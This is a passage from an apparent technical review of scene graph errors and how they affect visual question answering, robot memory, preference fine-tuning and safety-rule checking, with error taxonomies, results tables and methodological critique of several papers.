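People checked a sample and judged 93.8% of object labels, 88.3% of attributes and 85.4% of relationships correct. About 86% of the relationship errors were wrong predicates, mostly where objects were hidden or crowded together, and the rest were wrong start or end times. If the sample is representative, the dataset has nearly a million incorrect relationships. If errors were independent, a chain of three relationships would be entirely correct only 62% of the time.

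These accuracies don't measure how many labels are missing. The automatic labels average about ten objects and ten relationships per video. For a test set of 100 videos, experts labelled about 32 objects and 33 relationships per video. The experts worked on different videos and also labelled parts such as wheels, but the gap suggests that the automatic graphs omit many objects and relationships.

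GPT-5's score on the expert-labelled videos supports this. Given the correct object tracks, GPT-5 found 19.4% of the labelled relationships. TRASER, a smaller model that Gao and colleagues trained partly on the new dataset, found 18.7%. GPT-5 may therefore produce mostly correct relationships but omit most of those that experts would include. Newer general-purpose models may do better.

The scoring was also lenient. A language model compared each predicted word with the expert's label, counting synonyms, broader or narrower terms and partial overlaps in meaning as matches. This avoids rejecting "person" when the label is "human", but it could also accept "on" when the label is "standing on". The score therefore can't show whether vague predicates have become less common.

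### Seven kinds of graph error

A low recall doesn't identify what went wrong. The following classification separates errors that need different corrections.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Missed object | MotifNet's detector missed a house, so the graph had no node for it. |
| Wrong object | The detector used by ObjectGraphs labelled a skater "dog". |
| Missed relation | A generator tested by Tang and colleagues failed to report that someone was eating. |
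| Wrong relation | The same generator linked a girl and a kite with "holding", although she wasn't touching it. |
| Wrong direction | A graph contains (man, chasing, dog) when the dog is chasing the man. |
| Lost identity | A tracker confuses two people, so the one who mounts a horse appears to change into the one standing beside it. |
| Relation outside the vocabulary | A graph limited to 50 predicates has no label for "ready to be grasped". |

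One error can cause several others. When the detector missed the house, the graph also lost five labelled relationships involving it. Wrong object names can also lead to wrong predicates, because generators rely heavily on the names. To find the original error, someone can correct the object and rerun the relationship step. If the predicate is still wrong, the object was not the only problem.

When researchers compare a generated graph with a human one, a missed relation and a missing label both appear as an edge that only one graph has, so a person has to check the image to see which graph is right. Lost identity is harder to find this way because every frame can be correct by itself while the connection between frames is wrong.

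If a relationship is outside the vocabulary, the generator has to leave it out or choose something vaguer, such as "near", however good its detection is. An open vocabulary solves this for many relationships, but not for changes to a single object, such as a microwave opening, or for relationships that involve three objects. For example, a graph can record that a child standing between two parked cars is beside each of them, but both edges would also be true if the cars were on the same side of the child.

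## How graph errors change answers to questions about images

A missing or false edge makes a graph describe a scene less accurately, but it affects a model's answer only if the model uses that edge. Question answering is a good way to measure this effect because researchers can replace, damage or repair the graph, ask the same question and compare the answers.

### From a question to steps on a graph

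Shi, Zhang and Li (2018), in *Explainable and Explicit Visual Reasoning over Scene Graphs*, built a system that answers questions by moving attention around a scene graph. Every object and every edge has an attention weight between 0 and 1. A separate network translates the question into a program, which combines four kinds of module:

- *AttendNode* gives high weights to objects that match a description, such as "cube".
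- *AttendEdge* does the same for relationships, such as "left".
- *Transfer* moves attention from one object to another along the attended edges.
- *Logic* combines weights. "And" takes the smaller of two weights, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts a weight from 1.

If $a_i$ is the weight of object $i$ and $W_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge from $i$ to $j$, Transfer gives object $j$ the new weight

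$$a'_j = \sum_i W_{ij}\, a_i.$$

If any new weight exceeds 1, the system divides them all by the largest.

One question in the paper asks how many things are either big objects behind the big grey block or tiny brown rubber balls. Suppose the scene has four objects: the grey block, a big red cylinder and a tiny green ball behind it, and a tiny brown rubber ball in front of it. With a perfect graph, the weights would change as follows.

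| Step | Grey block | Red cylinder | Green ball | Brown ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the big grey block | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move to objects behind it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Keep the big ones ("and") | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Find tiny brown rubber balls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Combine the last two rows ("or") | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The system adds up the final weights, and a small network turns the total into the answer "2". If the graph were missing the edge between the block and the cylinder, the cylinder would never receive attention, and the answer would be "1".

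### Perfect graphs, detected graphs and real photographs

Shi and colleagues tested the modules on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated images of simple coloured shapes, and on a variant called CoGenT. In CoGenT's training images, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. One test keeps these colours, and another swaps them between the two shapes. All the results below use correct programs.

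| Images | Correct graphs | Detected graphs |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 100% | 97.9% |
| CoGenT, same colours | 100% | 98.3% |
| CoGenT, swapped colours | 100% | 72.2% |

The detected graphs often had inaccurate positions or merged two neighbouring objects into one, but these errors lowered accuracy on CLEVR by only about two points. Accuracy fell much more when the colours changed. The nodes of the detected graphs contain visual features instead of names, and the system had learned to tell cubes from cylinders by colour. A display of its steps would show which objects it selected as cubes, but not that it had selected them by colour.

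On VQAv2, a set of questions about real photographs, accuracy was 67.5%. It would be wrong to blame the whole gap between 100% and 67.5% on graph errors, because much else changed:

- The graphs have no named relationships. Each edge is just the visual features of its two objects joined together.
- VQAv2 has no correct programs, so the system learns to blend modules instead of following a fixed sequence.
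- The final classifier also receives the question directly, so it can answer partly from the wording.
- The questions are more varied, with 3,000 possible answers instead of 28.

VQAv2 also has no correct graphs to substitute for the detected ones. The closest comparison is with an earlier system that scored 66.3% by attending to objects without a graph. Ji and colleagues could make a more direct comparison for actions because they had both predicted and human-labelled graphs of the same videos.

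Examples of failure have a similar weakness. *GHR-VQA* (Brilli, Pitsikalis and Maragos, 2025) answers questions about videos from predicted scene graphs and reports failures when the generator misses small or hidden objects. The missing objects are a plausible cause, but the paper does not test this by adding them to the graphs and repeating the questions. Its largest reported gain, 9.47 points on questions about objects and relationships, is also unreliable because it compares the system's score on a sample of the dataset with another system's score on the full dataset. On the same sample, the two systems scored 49.8% and 49.73%.

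### An explanation written after the answer

Ghosh, Burachas and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Visual Question Answering Using Scene Graphs*, use the graph only after a separate model has answered. That model receives the image and the question. It produces an answer and an attention map, a 7 × 7 grid of weights over the image. A program then ranks the phrases that annotators wrote about regions of the photograph:

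$$\text{score} = \text{attention} \times \text{language score} \times \frac{\sqrt{\text{length}}}{\log(\text{area})}.$$

The first factor is the total attention inside the region. The second, from a language model, estimates how well the phrase fits the question and answer. The rest favours longer phrases and smaller regions. For the question "What is this game?" and the answer "Tennis", one explanation is "The picture shows: a tennis player hitting a ball".

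Four people from the research group rated nearly 2,000 explanations for about 220 questions without knowing which method had produced each one. Explanations that used the attention map scored higher than those without it for 52% of questions, lower for 28%, and the same for the rest. The raters judged relevance, so the study measures the explanations' plausibility.

The attention map connects the explanation to the answering model only loosely. It shows where the model put weight, but the explanation's words come from annotators and a language model that already has the answer. Deleting the tennis player from the graph would change the explanation but not the answer, "Tennis".

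### Scene graphs as a robot's memory

In *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory*, Pandey, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied a system whose only record of what it has seen is a set of scene graphs. A simulated robot walks through several rooms of a house, and a vision-language model generates a scene graph of each view. A program merges the graphs into a text that lists the objects in each room, when the robot saw them and how they were related. A model then receives this text and a blank image, and answers multiple-choice questions, such as whether the robot saw a sink before a houseplant.

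To measure what the graphs contain, the researchers wrote a fixed rule for answering each of eight types of question. For a question about order, the rule compares when the two objects were first seen. If the graph lacks the evidence a rule needs, the rule gives no answer, which counts as wrong. *Answerability* is the share of questions that the rules answer correctly.

The original graphs were poor. They included 24.1% of the visible types of object, and 57% of the false detections were of types that never appeared anywhere on the robot's route. Room labels changed 13.6 times per walk, although the true room label changed only 2.1 times. The researchers then made a series of repairs:

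- They used sharper images and a prompt with a fixed list of object names.
- They renamed some types that the model often confused, such as desks and dining tables, and deleted 25 unreliable types. A milder version deleted only nine.
- They gave all views between two doorways the same room label, using the simulator's record of when the robot passed through a door.

The table shows the cumulative effect on 800 questions from 200 walks.

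| Graphs | Object F1 | Correct room | Answerability (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6% | 45.2% | 27.2% (24.1 to 30.4) |
| Sharper images and fixed names | 48.8% | 49.1% | 36.2% (33.1 to 39.4) |
| Plus renaming and deletion | 56.3% | 49.1% | 35.2% (31.9 to 38.6) |
| Plus room labels from doorways | 56.3% | 71.8% | 37.4% (34.2 to 40.6) |
| All repairs, milder deletion | 55.4% | 71.8% | 39.9% (36.5 to 43.4) |

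Most of the improvement came from finding more objects. Deleting unreliable types made the object lists more accurate but removed objects that some questions were about. Answerability on questions about order fell from 46.6% to 32.9%. The overall fall of one point was too small to distinguish from chance (−3.12 to +1.12).

Assigning objects to the wrong room reduced answerability even when recognition was perfect. With correct objects and rooms from the simulator, answerability was 80.4% when the graph listed each object under the room it stood in. It fell to 59.9% when the graph used the robot's own room, which is wrong for anything seen through a doorway. This drop of 20.5 percentage points was larger than the gain from the repairs.

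The researchers also introduced errors into the record of doorway crossings. Shifting the crossings by up to eight frames lowered answerability by only 0.45 points. Omitting a quarter of them lowered it by 3.21 points (2.10 to 4.33), and adding false crossings at the same rate lowered it by 3.94 (2.75 to 5.15). A robot that had to detect doorways itself would probably lose some of the benefit of the room labels.

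### Which errors cost the most

Answerability is a property of the graphs, so Pandey and colleagues also measured how changes to the memory affect a trained model. The model trained on the original graphs answered 71.4% of questions correctly. The researchers then changed its memory without retraining it. In the first five rows, correct information from the simulator replaces part or all of the predicted graph.

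| Change to the memory | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Correct relationships | −0.19 (−1.44 to +1.06) |
| Correct rooms | +0.62 (−1.25 to +2.50) |
| Correct objects | +2.31 (+0.31 to +4.31) |
| Correct objects and rooms | +3.00 (+0.62 to +5.44) |
| Entirely correct graph | +2.75 (+0.50 to +5.00) |
| Lines in random order | −2.56 (−4.56 to −0.69) |
| Times of sightings removed | −4.94 (−7.44 to −2.44) |
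| Memory of a different walk | −8.12 (−11.12 to −5.12) |

Of the three separate corrections, only correcting the objects clearly helped. Correcting the relationships made no measurable difference, although the original graphs contained only 1.1% of the true relationships. But none of the eight question types is about how two objects are related, so this result is not evidence that relationships are unimportant in general.

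These replacements probably understate how much graph errors reduce accuracy, because the model had learned to answer from faulty graphs. Models trained and tested on correct graphs were 12.00 points more accurate than those trained and tested on the original ones (9.06 to 14.88). With the repaired graphs, the gain was 4.44 points (2.19 to 6.69), and almost all of it came from questions about when the robot saw things.

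A model trained without memory still scored 64.8%, where random guessing would score 33%, so it must have learned which answers are common for each type of question. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer came from the graph. There is stronger evidence in a second test, where the model trained with memory was given the memory of a different walk and its score fell eight points, to about the level of the model without memory.

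All these comparisons are exploratory because the researchers made two design choices after seeing test data. The intervals don't account for those choices. A firm result would require testing the finished system on new houses.

### When a wrong graph works as well as the right one

The same study includes a test with 2,362 questions about real videos of indoor scenes. This time the answering model, Qwen3-VL-8B, also received 16 frames from the video. It scored 47.3% with frames alone and 44.0% with the text from the graphs added, a loss of 3.32 points (1.80 to 4.81). When the text described a different scene, the score was 43.8%, statistically indistinguishable from the score with the right text.

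If the model had relied heavily on the graph, a graph of the wrong scene should have lowered its score more. Pandey and colleagues suggest that the extra text may distract the model or conflict with the frames, or that the model may not use the graph at all. The effect may also differ between tasks, which the average would not show. On questions about the order in which objects appeared, the model scored 53.8% with the right graph and 46.2% with the wrong one, so it may have used the graph for those questions. This test used one answering model and left out the deletion and doorway repairs.

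Changing a graph can show that an answer depends on it only if the model reads the graph. In the first experiment, the graph was the model's only visual evidence, and changing it changed the answers. In the method of Ghosh and colleagues, the answering model never receives the graph, so changing the graph can't show why that model gave its answers. Even when a model reads the graph, a fall in average accuracy doesn't show why it gave a particular answer. To find that out, researchers have to change the triple named in the explanation and ask the same question again.

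### Training models on faulty reasoning

Damaged graphs can also supply training examples. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SceneAlign*, use them to train vision-language models that write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o draws a scene graph for an image and a question, and the model being trained writes a chain of reasoning based on it. The researchers then find the part of the graph that the chain mentions and change it in one of four ways:

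- *Swap* reverses a relationship, so that (man, holding, paper) becomes (paper, holding, man).
- *Replace* substitutes a less relevant element from the same scene.
- *Shorten* removes an element that the reasoning needs.
- *Overthink* adds irrelevant details.

The model writes a new chain from each damaged graph. These chains should sound plausible but contain a specific error about the scene. Training with direct preference optimisation then makes the model more likely to produce the correct chain than the faulty ones.

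To avoid faulty examples that are too easy or too similar to the correct one, a filter keeps damaged graphs whose overlap with the original is between 0.3 and 0.7:

$$J = \frac{|U^- \cap U^+|}{|U^- \cup U^+|}.$$

As the paper defines them, $U^+$ and $U^-$ contain the attributes and pairs of related objects in the original and damaged graphs, but not the predicates. If the only change is to a predicate, such as from "on" to "holding", the overlap is still 1 and the filter discards the example, although the method is meant to teach this kind of error.

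The table gives each model's accuracy before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on correct chains alone, and after the full method. HallusionBench tests whether illusions or prior expectations mislead models, and GQA asks about objects and their relationships.

| Model | HallusionBench | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 34.28% → 53.28% → 58.25% | 69.4% → 69.6% → 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 57.65% → 62.10% → 65.35% | 62.4% → 63.0% → 63.0% |
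| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.31% → 60.34% → 62.88% | 71.8% → 71.4% → 71.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 49.58% → 57.84% → 61.72% | 60.2% → 60.4% → 60.8% |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 26.81% → 39.35% → 46.89% | 73.0% → 73.0% → 73.4% |

On HallusionBench, correct chains account for more than half of the gain in every model. Faulty chains add another 2.5 to 7.5 points. Scores on GQA barely change, which is surprising for a method designed to improve reasoning about relationships.

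As with the action recognisers tested on Charades, higher accuracy doesn't establish that the models' written explanations of their reasoning became more faithful. When the model learns to prefer one chain of reasoning over another, its input includes both the image and the correct scene graph, so it could reject a faulty chain by comparing it with the graph, without using the image. Training the same model with the wrong image but the right graph would show how much it relies on this shortcut.

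### Building only what a rule asks for

The neural modules of Shi and colleagues take a general graph of the image and select the part relevant to the question. GUARDEN, the system Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) present in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, checks images against safety rules. It starts from each rule and builds only the part of the graph needed to check it.

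A language model first splits the rule into simple statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". For example, a British advertising rule restricts gambling advertisements that appeal strongly to children. In GUARDEN's version, an advertisement breaks the rule if a character, the text or the advertisement as a whole appeals strongly to children, and the advertiser has taken no steps to limit that appeal. For each statement, a vision-language model lists the objects and relationships to look for. Detectors search for the objects, fixed geometric rules decide most relationships, and the program combines the results into a verdict.

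Kim and colleagues tested GUARDEN on AI-generated images based on four sets of rules. Its average F1 score was 78.7, compared with 68.9 for the best alternative. They also tested the system with parts removed.

| Version | Food | Construction | Social media | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 84.4 | 86.4 | 69.0 | 74.9 |
| No relationships | 77.7 | 52.0 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Statements judged from the image, without a graph | 75.9 | 80.5 | 64.7 | 53.4 |

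Relationships matter far more here than in the robot's memory, presumably because the rules refer to them. But the comparison overstates the harm from missing edges, because the version without relationships also drops every statement about a relationship from the rule. The reduced versions' advertising scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 10 to 13 points.

### When leaving things out is safe

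A graph can safely omit an object if nothing about that object could change the answer. This is easier to ensure when the question is known before the graph is built, as in GUARDEN, which has the rule before it processes the image. The robot's memory had to support questions that nobody had asked yet, so deleting an unreliable type of object could remove information needed to answer one of them.

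Suppose a kitchen rule forbids touching food with an ungloved hand. The graph can omit a poster on the wall or a rat on the counter without changing the verdict, because neither affects whether the rule is broken. But a verdict of "no violation" does not mean the kitchen is safe. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GUARDEN can cover only what its rules cover.

Omissions are riskier when the rule needs the missing object. If the detector misses the hand, the system finds no violation, and if it finds the hand but misses the glove, the system reports a violation that didn't happen. Kim and colleagues call these misses "silent gaps". To reduce them, a vision-language model suggests other names for the missing object until the detector finds it, and the system saves the successful names to use on later images. After 500 to 600 statements, the detector's first attempt still missed about 20% of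 visible targets for food rules, 18% for social media, 10% for construction and 5% for advertising. The final rates should be lower, because these misses were counted before the system tried other names for the target.

New names can't help if the vision-language model never lists the object. An object missing from the graph may therefore be absent from the image, missed by the detector or never searched for. CAIDLOGIC, the system for driving scenes, has a separate value for a lack of evidence, but GUARDEN's statements can only be true or false. If the system showed the list of requested objects beside the verdict, with the detector's confidence for each, a person could see whether it had searched for the glove.
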